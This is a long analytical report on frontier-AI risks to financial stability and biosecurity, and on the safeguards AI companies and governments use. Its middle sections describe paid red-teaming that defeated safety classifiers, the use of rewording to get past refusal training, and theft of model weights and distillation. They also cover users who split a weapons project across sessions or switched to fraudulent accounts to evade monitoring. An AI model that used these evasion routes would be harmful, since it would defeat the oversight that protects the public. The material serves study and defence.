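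A bank that needs cash can sell bonds. If bank C needs £50 million and can only sell them quickly at 5% below the normal price, it loses about £2.6 million. The lower price also hurts other holders of those bonds, especially those who bought them with borrowed money.

A fund might own £100 million of bonds, bought with £95 million of borrowed money and £5 million of its own. Its lenders let it hold bonds worth up to 20 times its own money. If the price falls by 2%, the bonds are worth £98 million and the fund's own money shrinks to £3 million. It may now hold only £60 million of bonds, so it has to sell £38 million worth, which pushes the price down further. By this stage the losses have spread to firms that never used the original supplier.

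Markets may already be vulnerable to such an attack. The Financial Stability Board, or FSB (2026), warns that increased borrowing by stock-market investors could amplify a fall in prices. An attack could therefore do much more damage when investors are already nervous, and an attacker could wait until they are.

### The official assessments

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, warned in an August 2026 letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors that cyber risk from frontier AI (the most capable models) is the "most immediate concern". Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes his reasoning that AI may change the speed, scale and economics of attacks enough to undermine confidence across the whole system, especially because so many firms depend on a few suppliers. Bailey asked governments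 to support the safe release of new models, and financial firms to make sure they and their suppliers can recover from an attack. The FSB's summary of the letter cites no tests or incidents, so the reports that the ESRB and the Bank of England published in July are more useful as evidence.

The ESRB issued a formal warning as well as a report. The accompanying press release, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), states that the board raised its rating of systemic cyber risk to "severe" in June. The ESRB argues that AI cuts the time attackers need to exploit a newly found flaw from weeks to hours. It expects AI to help attackers more at first and defenders more in the long run. It believes there is no fully effective way to limit the risk in the meantime.

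The ESRB's main measured evidence is one of the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Models from late 2025 completed 34% of it on average, while the newest models could finish it. The ESRB gives no probabilities for its scenarios.

*Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) asks for timely European access to new models, closer cooperation between authorities and private firms, and better protection for important payment and settlement systems. It also says that the European Central Bank told the largest banks to produce action plans by 31 October 2026.

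In July the Bank of England cautioned that the simulated networks in these tests were small and had nobody defending them, so a model that defeats them might still fail against a well-defended bank. GPT-6.2 Astra has since broken into a much harder network, but that network had no defenders either.

The Bank of England's more original argument is that repairing software flaws could itself strain banks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month, about 20 times its usual number. The security company Palo Alto Networks normally reports fewer than five flaws a month but reported 26 in May, most of which AI had found. These flaws were probably there all along, so finding them helps in the long run. In the meantime, banks have far more fixes to install, and each one could break something. The Bank of England expects this burden in all three of its scenarios, including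 the best one, where defenders stay ahead. In the middle scenario, large firms cope, but problems spread through shared suppliers. In the worst, flaws accumulate faster than anyone can fix them, and attackers exploit them at several firms at once.

It recommends acting faster on known flaws and raises the question of whether the most important firms need better ways to recover. Firms could rebuild their computers from scratch in an isolated environment, or a stand-in service could provide basic payments while the main one is down. It also calls for regulators to start using their powers over suppliers that many firms depend on.

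Agreement among these warnings is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent investigations, because Bailey leads two of the three bodies and both July reports rely on tests by the same institute. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) for November nevertheless describes the threat as more prominent than in July, partly because open-weight models and AI agents have improved.

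### Why past incidents stayed contained

Sceptics can point out that the financial system has survived some very large failures. The 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank, for example, was serious but did not threaten the world's payments. The thieves broke into the bank and sent 35 payment instructions to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which blocked 30 of them. One of the other five sent $20 million to Sri Lanka, where a misspelling made a bank suspicious and the money was returned. The other four sent $81 million to the Philippines, where most of it disappeared through casinos.

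The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 affected far more organisations. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. The ESRB cites estimates that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion. It also disrupted banks and stock exchanges, but it did not cause a financial crisis.

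Central banks can also lend very large sums. In 1985 a software fault at the Bank of New York stopped it from delivering government bonds it had sold, but it still had to pay for the bonds it received. The Federal Reserve lent it more than $20 billion overnight. The bank fixed the fault and repaid the loan.

Exchanges can cancel trades as well. After American share prices briefly collapsed in May 2010, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Large payments between banks are harder to undo, because many payment systems make them legally final so that the recipient can safely spend the money. As the Bangladesh case shows, stopping a payment before it goes out is much easier than getting the money back.

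This record is good evidence that the system can cope with one large failure at a time. It has also coped with more incidents recently. Oakes said in a speech at a London banking summit that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre counted over 200 nationally significant cyber incidents in 2025, up from 89 in 2024.

### Many attacks at once

The ESRB accepts that past attacks have usually stayed local, but argues that this is because attacks rarely succeed and seldom overlap. AI could make them succeed more often and overlap more. Unlike an attack, the CrowdStrike outage was an accident, so the company wanted to end it as quickly as possible and nobody was breaking the computers again as technicians repaired them.

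The closest precedent for a deliberate attack is probably NotPetya, destructive software that spread through an update to a Ukrainian tax program in 2017. It disrupted several Ukrainian banks at once, along with large companies around the world. Ukraine's banking system survived, but NotPetya did not specifically target the systems that every bank needs.

Repair would also be slower after an attack on many banks at once. Suppose a supplier has enough specialists to restore two banks a week. A single affected bank would be back within days, but if 20 were hit, the last would wait ten weeks, by which time many of its customers would have left. The Bank of England warns that suppliers might be unable to help all their clients at the same time. Central banks can create money for a loan in minutes, but this would not relieve a shortage of specialists.

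Regulators are only now rehearsing for a financial attack that uses AI. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), in October 2026 a British industry group simulated the failure of a global cloud provider. The authorities planned a December exercise on coordinating their response to several AI-related incidents at once. The Bank of England will add a frontier AI scenario to its 2027 stress test, which examines how firms would restore their services. These exercises can reveal that two banks are counting on the same emergency supplier, or that nobody knows whom to call, but they can't show how frightened customers would behave. A plan may also work less well in a real attack than it appears to on paper.

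### Which defences would help most

Backup records are the best protection against the worst outcome, in which nobody knows who owns what. They need to be somewhere an intruder on the main network can't reach. If an attacker has been quietly changing balances for a month, recent backups will also be wrong, and the bank has to find an older, clean copy and replay a month of transactions. Other banks' records help, because two banks both record a payment between them. Regularly comparing those records would also catch false entries sooner.

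Trading halts give people time to check a rumour and limit the number of trades that may later have to be sorted out. American exchanges pause for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls by 7%, pause again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. They paused four times in March 2020, during the panic over COVID-19. A halt doesn't repair anything, and investors who need cash may sell whatever they still can in other markets.

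Installing software fixes sooner is necessary but risky, because a fix can cause an outage. A security update caused the CrowdStrike outage, for example. Suppose a bank installs ten important fixes a month, and one fix in 200 causes an outage. The bank will have an outage about every 20 months. If the number of fixes rises twentyfold, as it did for Firefox, it will have one about every month. Rushing the tests would make outages more frequent, but testing slowly leaves known flaws unfixed for longer. Banks can reduce the danger by trying each fix on a few computers first, though this causes some delay.

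That delay matters more than it used to. A researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the supplier privately and allows up to 90 days for a fix before publishing, a practice called coordinated disclosure. This works well if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime, but someone is much more likely to find it when attackers have similar AI. Releasing the fix also reveals the flaw, because an attacker can study what the fix changed. The ESRB reports that current models can use those changes to produce a working attack in well under a day.

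Suppliers may struggle to fix flaws as fast as even honest researchers find them. According to the Bank of England, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software by 22 May 2026, and the company had reported 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers. Many of the rest were presumably false alarms or awaiting checks. Reporting them all at once would have overwhelmed the maintainers, some of whom are volunteers.

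Early access to new models can help defenders get ahead of attackers. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak let selected banks, technology companies and governments search for flaws with models that the public can't use. The head start may be short. The Bank of England cites evidence that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months, which is not long for a bank that needs years to replace an old system. Access has also been uneven. The ESRB reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its scheme, citing American export controls. Banks that use the same software benefit from sharing what they find, and the Bank of England set up a forum for this in July.

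Moving to post-quantum cryptography protects against attacks by quantum computers but doesn't fix faulty software. A bank can't complete the move alone, because the bank at the other end of a payment has to support the new system too. The recent lattice results are a reason to design software so that engineers can replace a cryptographic method without rebuilding everything around it.

If a bank can improve only one of these, it should probably choose recovery. No bank will fix every flaw, and an attacker needs to find only one that remains. But a bank that has practised rebuilding its systems from clean records can survive an attack it failed to prevent.

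### Recovering from an attack and from an epidemic

A financial attack is probably much easier to recover from than an epidemic, because officials can halt financial activity while they respond. In March 1933, during a run on American banks, President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country for about a week. Soon after the banks reopened, customers brought back much of the cash they had withdrawn. Officials can't pause an epidemic this way, and if infections double every four days, a week's delay more than triples the number of people infected.

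Money is largely a record of what people owe one another. A government can correct a false balance or compensate its owner, but it can't bring back someone who has died of a disease.

Closing the banks would do more harm now than in 1933 because shops and employers depend on electronic payments. A long outage could leave people without food or medicine. Some of the damage would be permanent, since stolen secrets can't be made secret again and a business that runs out of money while it waits for a payment may never reopen. A severe banking crisis can also hold back an economy for years. Recovery depends on electricity and telephone networks too, and an attacker might use the same AI against those.

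An epidemic is easier to contain than a financial attack in one respect, because survivors often have some immunity to the next wave. A bank that fixes a flaw is protected only against attacks that use that flaw, and the attacker can try a different one the following week.

A mistake about a biological weapon could be far harder to put right than one about a financial attack. An AI service can reasonably accept more risk when answering questions about bank software than about a dangerous virus, especially as the people who defend banks need many of the same answers.

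## Safeguards in the AI service

An AI company can try to stop people from getting dangerous answers by training the model to refuse, filtering conversations, keeping dangerous material out of the training data, checking who its users are, and watching their accounts for signs of a weapons project. It also has to protect the model from theft, because a thief could switch off most of these safeguards. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same.

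Suppose a scientist is making a vaccine from a weakened virus that grows too slowly to supply the laboratory, and asks an AI service what changes would make it grow faster. This is an ordinary problem for a vaccine maker, but a change that helps a virus grow can also make it more harmful, so someone working on a weapon might ask the same question.

### Training the model to refuse

After training on a vast amount of text, a language model will continue almost any passage, including one about making a poison. Developers then train it on examples of the behaviour they want, some of which show dangerous requests being refused. The model learns a general tendency to refuse such requests, which can extend to ones that nobody had thought of.

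Refusal training adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but it is unreliable. Rewording a request, or giving a reassuring reason for it, sometimes changes the response. Open-weight models give some idea of what refusal training achieves on its own, because people often run them without a separate filter. In the BioTIER tests, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused about half of the hazardous prompts, and DeepSeek-V3.1 very few. Much of that difference is presumably due to how much effort each developer put into refusal training.

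A model with only this safeguard would probably help the vaccine scientist, because the conversation sounds innocent and the model has no other information.

### Filtering questions and answers

Most published measurements concern classifiers, the separate models that check conversations. To train a classifier, Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of rules about what to allow and block. An AI model uses the rules to write examples of both kinds, and the classifier learns from these examples. The company can cover a new subject by writing new rules and retraining the classifier.

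According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version refused an extra 0.38% of a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. It used separate classifiers for questions and answers, so neither could assess how an innocent-looking question and an innocent-looking answer fitted together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that evaluates the answer alongside the question.

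They then paid people to try to defeat each system by finding one method that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk flaw if it worked on more than five questions and produced answers at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

| System | Test queries | High-risk flaws found | Flaws per million queries |
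|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The improvement from the first row to the second is uncertain because it depends on only two flaws. If the two systems were equally weak, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The testing times also suggest an improvement. Testers took an average of 27 hours to find each of the four methods that defeated the older system on all eight questions, and 100 hours to find the only such method against the single classifier.

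The third system saves money by sending only about 10% of conversations to the stronger classifier. The final version makes the first check even cheaper by using a *probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues ran this version on real conversations without letting it block any. It flagged 0.05% of them and cost less than a fortieth as much to run as the single classifier, which probably adds around 1% to the cost of running the model.

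In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that defeated the final version on all eight questions. This is a good result, but that is roughly what one full-time employee works in a year, and a government could devote far more time. Experts outside the paid programme had already defeated the previous version using automated tools.

Getting past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two ways around the older filters on a hard multiple-choice science test, where guessing would score about 25%. Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. An attacker who gets through may therefore receive much less accurate advice, although the two scores suggest that some methods reduce accuracy less than others.

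The 0.05% figure is for a filter aimed at weapons, measured across all kinds of conversations, most of which have nothing to do with biology. A broader filter hinders biologists much more. Anthropic deliberately gave Claude Fable 5's biology filter a safety margin, which blocks questions that are very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones. It later narrowed the margin by rewriting the constitution with advice from outside experts and retraining the classifier.

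Unlike a check on the question alone, the classifier can take into account whether the answer to the vaccine question gives general advice about growing cells or lists changes that would make the virus more dangerous. It still has no reliable information about who is asking.

### Leaving dangerous material out

Refusals and filters are meant to stop a model from revealing what it has learned. Developers can instead remove the most dangerous documents from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on models trained from scratch. The filtered models kept their general knowledge, but they did no better than chance on questions about weapons-related biology when the possible answers were not listed.

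Filtering worked about as well as "circuit breaking", a method of retraining a finished model so that its internal processing breaks down when it begins to produce dangerous material. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, but filtering did slightly better on the others and, on average, held up better against one type of automated attack.

These models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data, and a research-capable AI tool is valuable because it can produce answers that are in no document. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the conversation. Filtering should therefore do more to stop a beginner who relies on what the model learned in training than a specialist who already has the papers.

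Removing the relevant virology from a model also affects every user equally, so the model may give a poor answer to a vaccine scientist as well as to an attacker. The developer could keep a fuller version for approved laboratories, but it would then have to decide which laboratories to approve.

### Checking who is asking

Tiered access gives verified users answers that the public cannot get. OpenAI has several levels of access. Organisations can apply through its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* to use its main models for legitimate biological work, and OpenAI asks them about their organisation and plans. For a related programme, it also considers an institution's biosafety and security controls.

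OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two further tiers of access for the company's specialist biology models. The Discovery tier supports everyday work, such as reviewing papers and planning experiments. The Research tier includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, and requires a separate review. OpenAI monitors use more strictly in Discovery than in Research, presumably because it checks Research users more thoroughly before admitting them. Neither tier allows organisations to share their access with outsiders.

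In August 2026, Anthropic still limited most biologists to its Opus models, but it was setting up a programme with the US government for access to the stronger Mythos models and had enrolled the first participants. It has also introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals versions of its models with looser biology safeguards.

The vaccine scientist would benefit a great deal from such a scheme, because an approved laboratory with a known vaccine project could get a full answer to a question that the service would not fully answer for an anonymous account. The scheme would exclude most impostors but do little to stop a trusted insider. The army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters worked at a leading biodefence laboratory and would probably have passed any such check.

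Applying also takes time and paperwork, which is easier for a large drug company than for a small public-health laboratory. OpenAI's academic offer for GPT-Rosalind is open only to laboratories at American universities, and applicants elsewhere need a business agreement. Neither company seems to have published how many applicants it rejects or how often approved users misuse their access, so the case for tiered access depends more on reasoning than on evidence that it works.

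*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) applies the idea to AI built specifically for biology. This would close a gap, because an attacker refused by a chatbot might turn to a specialised program that is free to download.

### Watching accounts over time

When someone splits a dangerous project into innocent-looking parts, an investigator who can review weeks of activity is more likely to recognise it than a filter that checks one part at a time. In 2025 Anthropic said it monitored activity on all its models for signs of misuse, including those without its strongest filters.

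Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a group in Yemen that was developing guided rockets and missiles and had spread its work across many Claude sessions to hide its purpose. Filters blocked many of the requests, and investigators linked the ones that got through. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation software that works without Claude. Monitoring can therefore uncover a project that filters miss, but often only after the model has helped with it.

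Banned users can also come back, as the operator of the chikungunya platform did. Anthropic says that the Chinese technology company Alibaba quickly switched to a second set of fraudulent accounts after losing nearly 5,000. A ban is probably more effective against an amateur with one account. It also works better if the company warns its competitors, as Anthropic did in several cases, because otherwise the user can move to another service.

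Monitoring depends on keeping records, but some business customers pay for services that don't store their conversations. They may have good reasons, such as protecting patients' details or unpublished results. The chikungunya platform used one of these services to hide its content. Anthropic concluded that providing help with advanced biology safely requires some data retention, as well as evidence about the user's account and institution. These requirements will put off some honest researchers, especially those who work for Anthropic's competitors or for foreign governments.

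The vaccine scientist's account history might show months of work on the same vaccine, or it might show no interest in vaccines and several questions about evading existing immunity. Neither history would prove the person's intent, but the second would justify a closer look.

### Guarding the model itself

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. Someone who copied them could run the model without the company's filters, identity checks or monitoring, and train it to stop refusing requests. The model would still lack whatever information the company had left out of the training data, at least at first.

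Companies limit which employees can access the model's weights and require more than one person to approve sensitive actions. They can also limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the model. If the weights take up one terabyte and the connection allows one megabyte per second, copying them takes about 11.6 days, which gives security staff time to notice. The company can still serve customers over a slow connection because written answers are tiny compared with the model.

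Anthropic introduced stronger security for model weights with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, mainly to prevent theft by criminals and other non-state groups. It did not claim that this would stop the most capable governments. Nobody seems to have published a test of weight security comparable to the tests of classifiers, and a company has good reason to keep the details secret. GPT-6.2 Astra's success against a hardened simulated network suggests that thieves are also getting better tools.

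A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights through *distillation*, training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says it observed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 in a campaign that it attributes to Alibaba. Its research found that a distilled model, which lacks Claude's safeguards, can gain dangerous biological abilities even if the copied conversations contain little biology, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so it has an interest in presenting distillation as dangerous. But if the finding is right, a biology filter cannot prevent this kind of copying, since most of the copied answers would be about other subjects.

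### Safeguards that fail together

Several weak safeguards can make a strong one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose refusal training misses 20% of dangerous requests, a classifier misses 5%, and monitoring misses half. If the failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.20 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.5%.

But the disguise that fools the model may also fool the classifier, because both are reading the same words. If the classifier misses half of the requests that the model has already accepted, the share rises to

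0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 5%,

which is ten times as high. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a company gains more from a safeguard that uses new information than from a second filter on the same text.

| Safeguard | Information it uses | Possible warning sign with the vaccine question |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The conversation | The user mentions wanting to hurt people |
| Classifier | The question and the answer together | The answer would make the virus more dangerous |
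| Training-data filtering | The documents, before anyone asks | None, since it treats all users alike |
| Tiered access | The user's identity, employer and laboratory | The laboratory does not exist |
| Account monitoring | Weeks of activity, logins and linked accounts | Earlier questions do not fit a vaccine project |

Weight security is meant to keep the other safeguards in place. It is not in the table because it uses no information about the question.

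A patient impostor with a convincing laboratory and a consistent story could still get past all these safeguards, as could a real vaccine scientist who meant harm. The safeguards should work much better against people who are careless, in a hurry or unable to pass as scientists, who probably make up most would-be attackers.

### Open-weight models

These safeguards don't stop someone who has a good enough model on their own computer. Users who run open-weight models themselves can leave out the filters, and nobody checks their identity or sees their questions. They can also retrain a model cheaply to remove its refusals. The developer cannot recall a model after release, even if it proves more dangerous than expected. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which could add filters, but an attacker can avoid the companies that do.

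The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are still behind the leading closed models, by four to eight months according to the Bank of England. If that estimate holds, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, would appear between March and July 2027. The gap may be wider in biology than in programming, since open-weight developers have concentrated on programming and agents. But it would have to be much wider to change the conclusion that safeguards on a closed model mostly delay misuse.

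Closed models will have improved by the time open-weight models match their current abilities, so an attacker who wants the most capable model will still have to get past a closed model's safeguards. However, if the abilities of last year's models are enough, the attacker may be able to use an open-weight model and avoid safeguards entirely.

Developers of open-weight models vary greatly in what they report. Before releasing GPT-oss in August 2025, OpenAI retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology, and judged that even this version did not reach the company's High level. This is the right kind of test because it measures how dangerous a determined user could make the model. Meta's documentation for Llama 4 describes tests for chemical and biological risks but gives no results. DeepSeek seems to have published no tests of whether its models help with biological weapons. Bengio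 and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such commitments remain voluntary.

Training-data filtering is the most promising safeguard for these models because the protection stays in the weights when they are copied. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. Restoring the knowledge takes a large collection of the right documents and some skill at training models, so filtering can protect against beginners but probably not against a government laboratory.

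### The case for openness

Supporters of open-weight models think concentrating such powerful technology in a few companies is itself a danger. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in 2024 that open models are safer because many people can examine them, and that wide access lets larger institutions keep smaller bad actors in check. In a foreword to the safety report by Bengio and colleagues, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, says "responsible openness" is essential, as is fair access to computing power and data.

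They also point to practical benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company, and a university can study how the model works. Users don't lose access when a foreign supplier suspends a service, as Anthropic did with its early-access scheme for finding software flaws. Open-weight models also answer some harmless questions that stricter closed models refuse, such as the one about the soap-like plant compound.

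Supporters say that critics should count only the risk a new release adds to what people can already do with the internet and existing models. By that standard, withholding a model only slightly better than its rivals achieves little. The standard is fair for judging one release but can mislead over a long series. If each of ten models increases an attacker's chance of success by 20% over the one before, no single release looks alarming, but together they make success about six times as likely.

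Most of the benefits that supporters of open-weight models describe don't require detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous. A developer could leave that knowledge out of the training data and still release a model that serves hospitals, programmers and most biologists well. The model would be less useful to vaccine researchers, but they could use a closed model through an approved programme. Filtering the data seems better than banning open-weight models or releasing them unfiltered, as long as it still works on much larger models, which nobody has yet shown publicly.

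### Which safeguards carry over to finance

Protecting a model's weights from theft works the same way whatever the model knows, and account monitoring needs only different warning signs for each subject. Classifiers also work on questions about attacking software. When users ask Claude Fable 5.2 to build attack tools, Anthropic sends the request to a weaker model, as it does with much of biology. Fable can help with routine security work, but Anthropic tells users to expect frequent diversions there too, so bank engineers are inconvenienced as virologists are.

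Tiered access may work even better for software than for biology, because a bank can prove that it runs a particular network, while a virologist can't prove a peaceful purpose. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Proof that someone runs a network is less useful for open-source software, because anyone may examine it and attackers can study their own copies.

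Filtering training data is mostly a safeguard against biological misuse. Dangerous virology is a small part of the data, and most users would never miss it. But the ability to find a flaw in a bank's software comes largely from general programming skill, and a developer who removed that skill would lose many of the model's customers.

Refusal training can cover an open request for help crashing a bank, but it is much less useful for research questions about markets. A regulator trying to prevent a bank run needs to know what makes depositors panic, and so does someone trying to start one. A filter strict enough to block questions about depositor panic would also block many ordinary questions in economics.

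## Controls on biological materials, and laws on AI developers

Someone who gets a dangerous answer about biology still has to use it to make a germ or toxin. Governments can make this harder by controlling materials and laboratories, and can limit the damage by finding outbreaks early and preparing vaccines. These measures work whichever AI gave the answer, so they also work against people who use open-weight models.

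The table gives the legal position in late 2026.

| Measure | United States | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Compulsory for federally funded buyers by October 2027 | Proposed for all suppliers, with adoption expected in 2027 | Voluntary guidance |
| Safety rules for commercial laboratories | Apply mainly to those with federal funding or listed germs | Apply whoever pays for the work | Apply whoever pays for the work |
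| Review of research that could be misused | A condition of federal funding, now under revision | National rules differ | Mostly left to funders and institutions |
| Outbreak reporting | States require doctors to report, then share data voluntarily | Governments must report serious cross-border threats within 24 hours | Doctors must report listed diseases |
| Emergency medicines | Regulators can authorise unapproved products | Regulators can approve products on incomplete data | Regulators can authorise unlicensed products |

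### Screening DNA orders

Biologists often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Before shipping, a careful company compares the sequence with those of known dangerous germs and toxins, and checks who the customer is. A match proves little, because vaccine makers order such sequences too. But the company can ask for evidence of a real laboratory before shipping, while a chatbot usually has less information about its user. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call DNA synthesis the key chokepoint because it turns a computer design into physical material.

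On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national screening policy for synthetic DNA, which will take full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's article *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the main rules. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters, verify their customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

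The 2024 framework that the policy replaces relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. NIST will now test the screening software. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which are machines that make DNA in a customer's laboratory. New machines must not run any job unless an approved screening system has authorised it.

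The largest gap is privately funded work. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers may screen private customers but are not required to. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, address screening, and NTI wants Congress to merge them into a law that covers every supplier.

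王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that American scientists broadly welcomed the policy but found other weaknesses. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy leaves older benchtop machines in use, and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it from anyone. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have enough money for all its new work.

The EU's proposed Biotech Act would go further by requiring all suppliers to screen orders, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Britain's 2024 guidance recommends similar checks but has no penalties. Many other countries have no policy. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. The share of orders screened is presumably much higher, since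 big companies are more likely to screen.

Screening systems don't always work. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered DNA from the 1918 pandemic flu virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped it, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to an industry group committed to screening. Most screening software also looks for resemblance to known threats, so it may miss a new design that does the same harm. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), calls for software that predicts what a sequence would do. This seems the right aim, but predicting function is difficult, and a cautious system could flag many harmless orders.

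Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen, and 90% of those catch a particular dangerous order. The chance that a supplier picked at random catches it is

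0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

A buyer who could keep trying after a refusal would have an 81% chance of finding at least one of five suppliers that missed the order, but if the first refusal brought in the police, the chance would stay at 28%. Reporting flagged orders could therefore do as much good as improving the software. The calculation also assumes that the buyer can't tell which suppliers are lax, and Monrad and colleagues want public disclosures to avoid revealing this.

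### Laboratories for hire

In the trials with beginners, AI advice did little to replace practical skill, but someone without that skill might be able to pay others to do the work. Contract research organisations do experiments for clients, and took in about $92 billion in 2025. Some now run cloud laboratories, where a customer designs an experiment on a computer and automated equipment carries it out, sometimes in another country.

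Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found no uniform or compulsory system in the United States for checking these laboratories' customers or screening their experiments. American biosafety requirements generally apply to them only if they take federal money. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend extending those requirements to all commercial laboratories. That would help prevent accidents, but a well-run laboratory could still do dangerous work for a malicious customer. EU and British safety laws apply regardless of funding but have a similar limitation.

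Customer checks would probably do more against misuse. A commercial laboratory is well placed to make them because it sees the whole experiment, whereas a DNA supplier sees only the order. That advantage shrinks if the laboratory is automated and nobody reads the plans. Clients also have good reasons to keep unpublished drug research secret, so a rule requiring checks would have to specify what the laboratory may look at and whom it may tell.

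### Oversight of risky research

Some legitimate research could produce a more dangerous pathogen. A 2024 American policy required extra review of federally funded experiments likely to make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist treatment. The policy focused on what an experiment might produce instead of listing forbidden techniques, which is sensible when AI can suggest techniques that no list includes.

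In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stricter replacement and a strategy for privately funded research. The White House science office missed its 120-day deadline and had published neither by August 2026, when the Harvard report appeared, so scientists had little idea what the permanent rules would be.

A separate American law covers everyone who holds certain listed germs and toxins, regardless of who funds their work. Britain also requires laboratories to tell the government if they hold listed germs or toxins. A newly designed germ may not be on any list. Developing one as a weapon is still a crime in the United States, so this gap matters most when prosecutors can't prove what the germ was for. Anthropic's investigators had the same difficulty establishing purpose in all five of their biology cases.

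Enforcement can also fail at the border. American officers there can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026).

### Finding an outbreak early

Most countries rely on doctors to notice and report unusual illness. This is slow if the first symptoms look like flu, or if an attacker has chosen a germ that takes weeks to make people ill. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say the United States has no system that continuously monitors the whole country for biological threats.

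They recommend testing sewage, which can reveal an infection before many people see a doctor. Ordinary tests check for one germ at a time, but *metagenomic sequencing* reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, so it could also detect a germ that nobody was looking for.

Suppose 100 people are infected at first and the number doubles every four days. If hospitals notice the outbreak after 32 days, 25,600 people have been infected. If sewage monitoring detects it after 20 days, 3,200 have been infected. These numbers are invented, but the difference is large whenever infections grow quickly.

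A new sequence in sewage may not signal an outbreak, though, because sewage is full of unfamiliar microbes. Somebody has to decide which of them justify alerting a health minister. Monitoring also misses places without sewers, and budgets tend to shrink between epidemics. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a dedicated fund that would last several years and release emergency money automatically. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) calls for investment in AI that helps with disease surveillance, diagnosis and treatment.

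### Vaccines and protective equipment

The first thoroughly tested COVID-19 vaccine was authorised in 2020, about 11 months after the virus's genome was published. Governments and vaccine organisations have since adopted a goal of 100 days. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call for a "warm start", in which manufacturers, laboratories and trial networks are partly ready before anyone knows which germ the vaccine must target.

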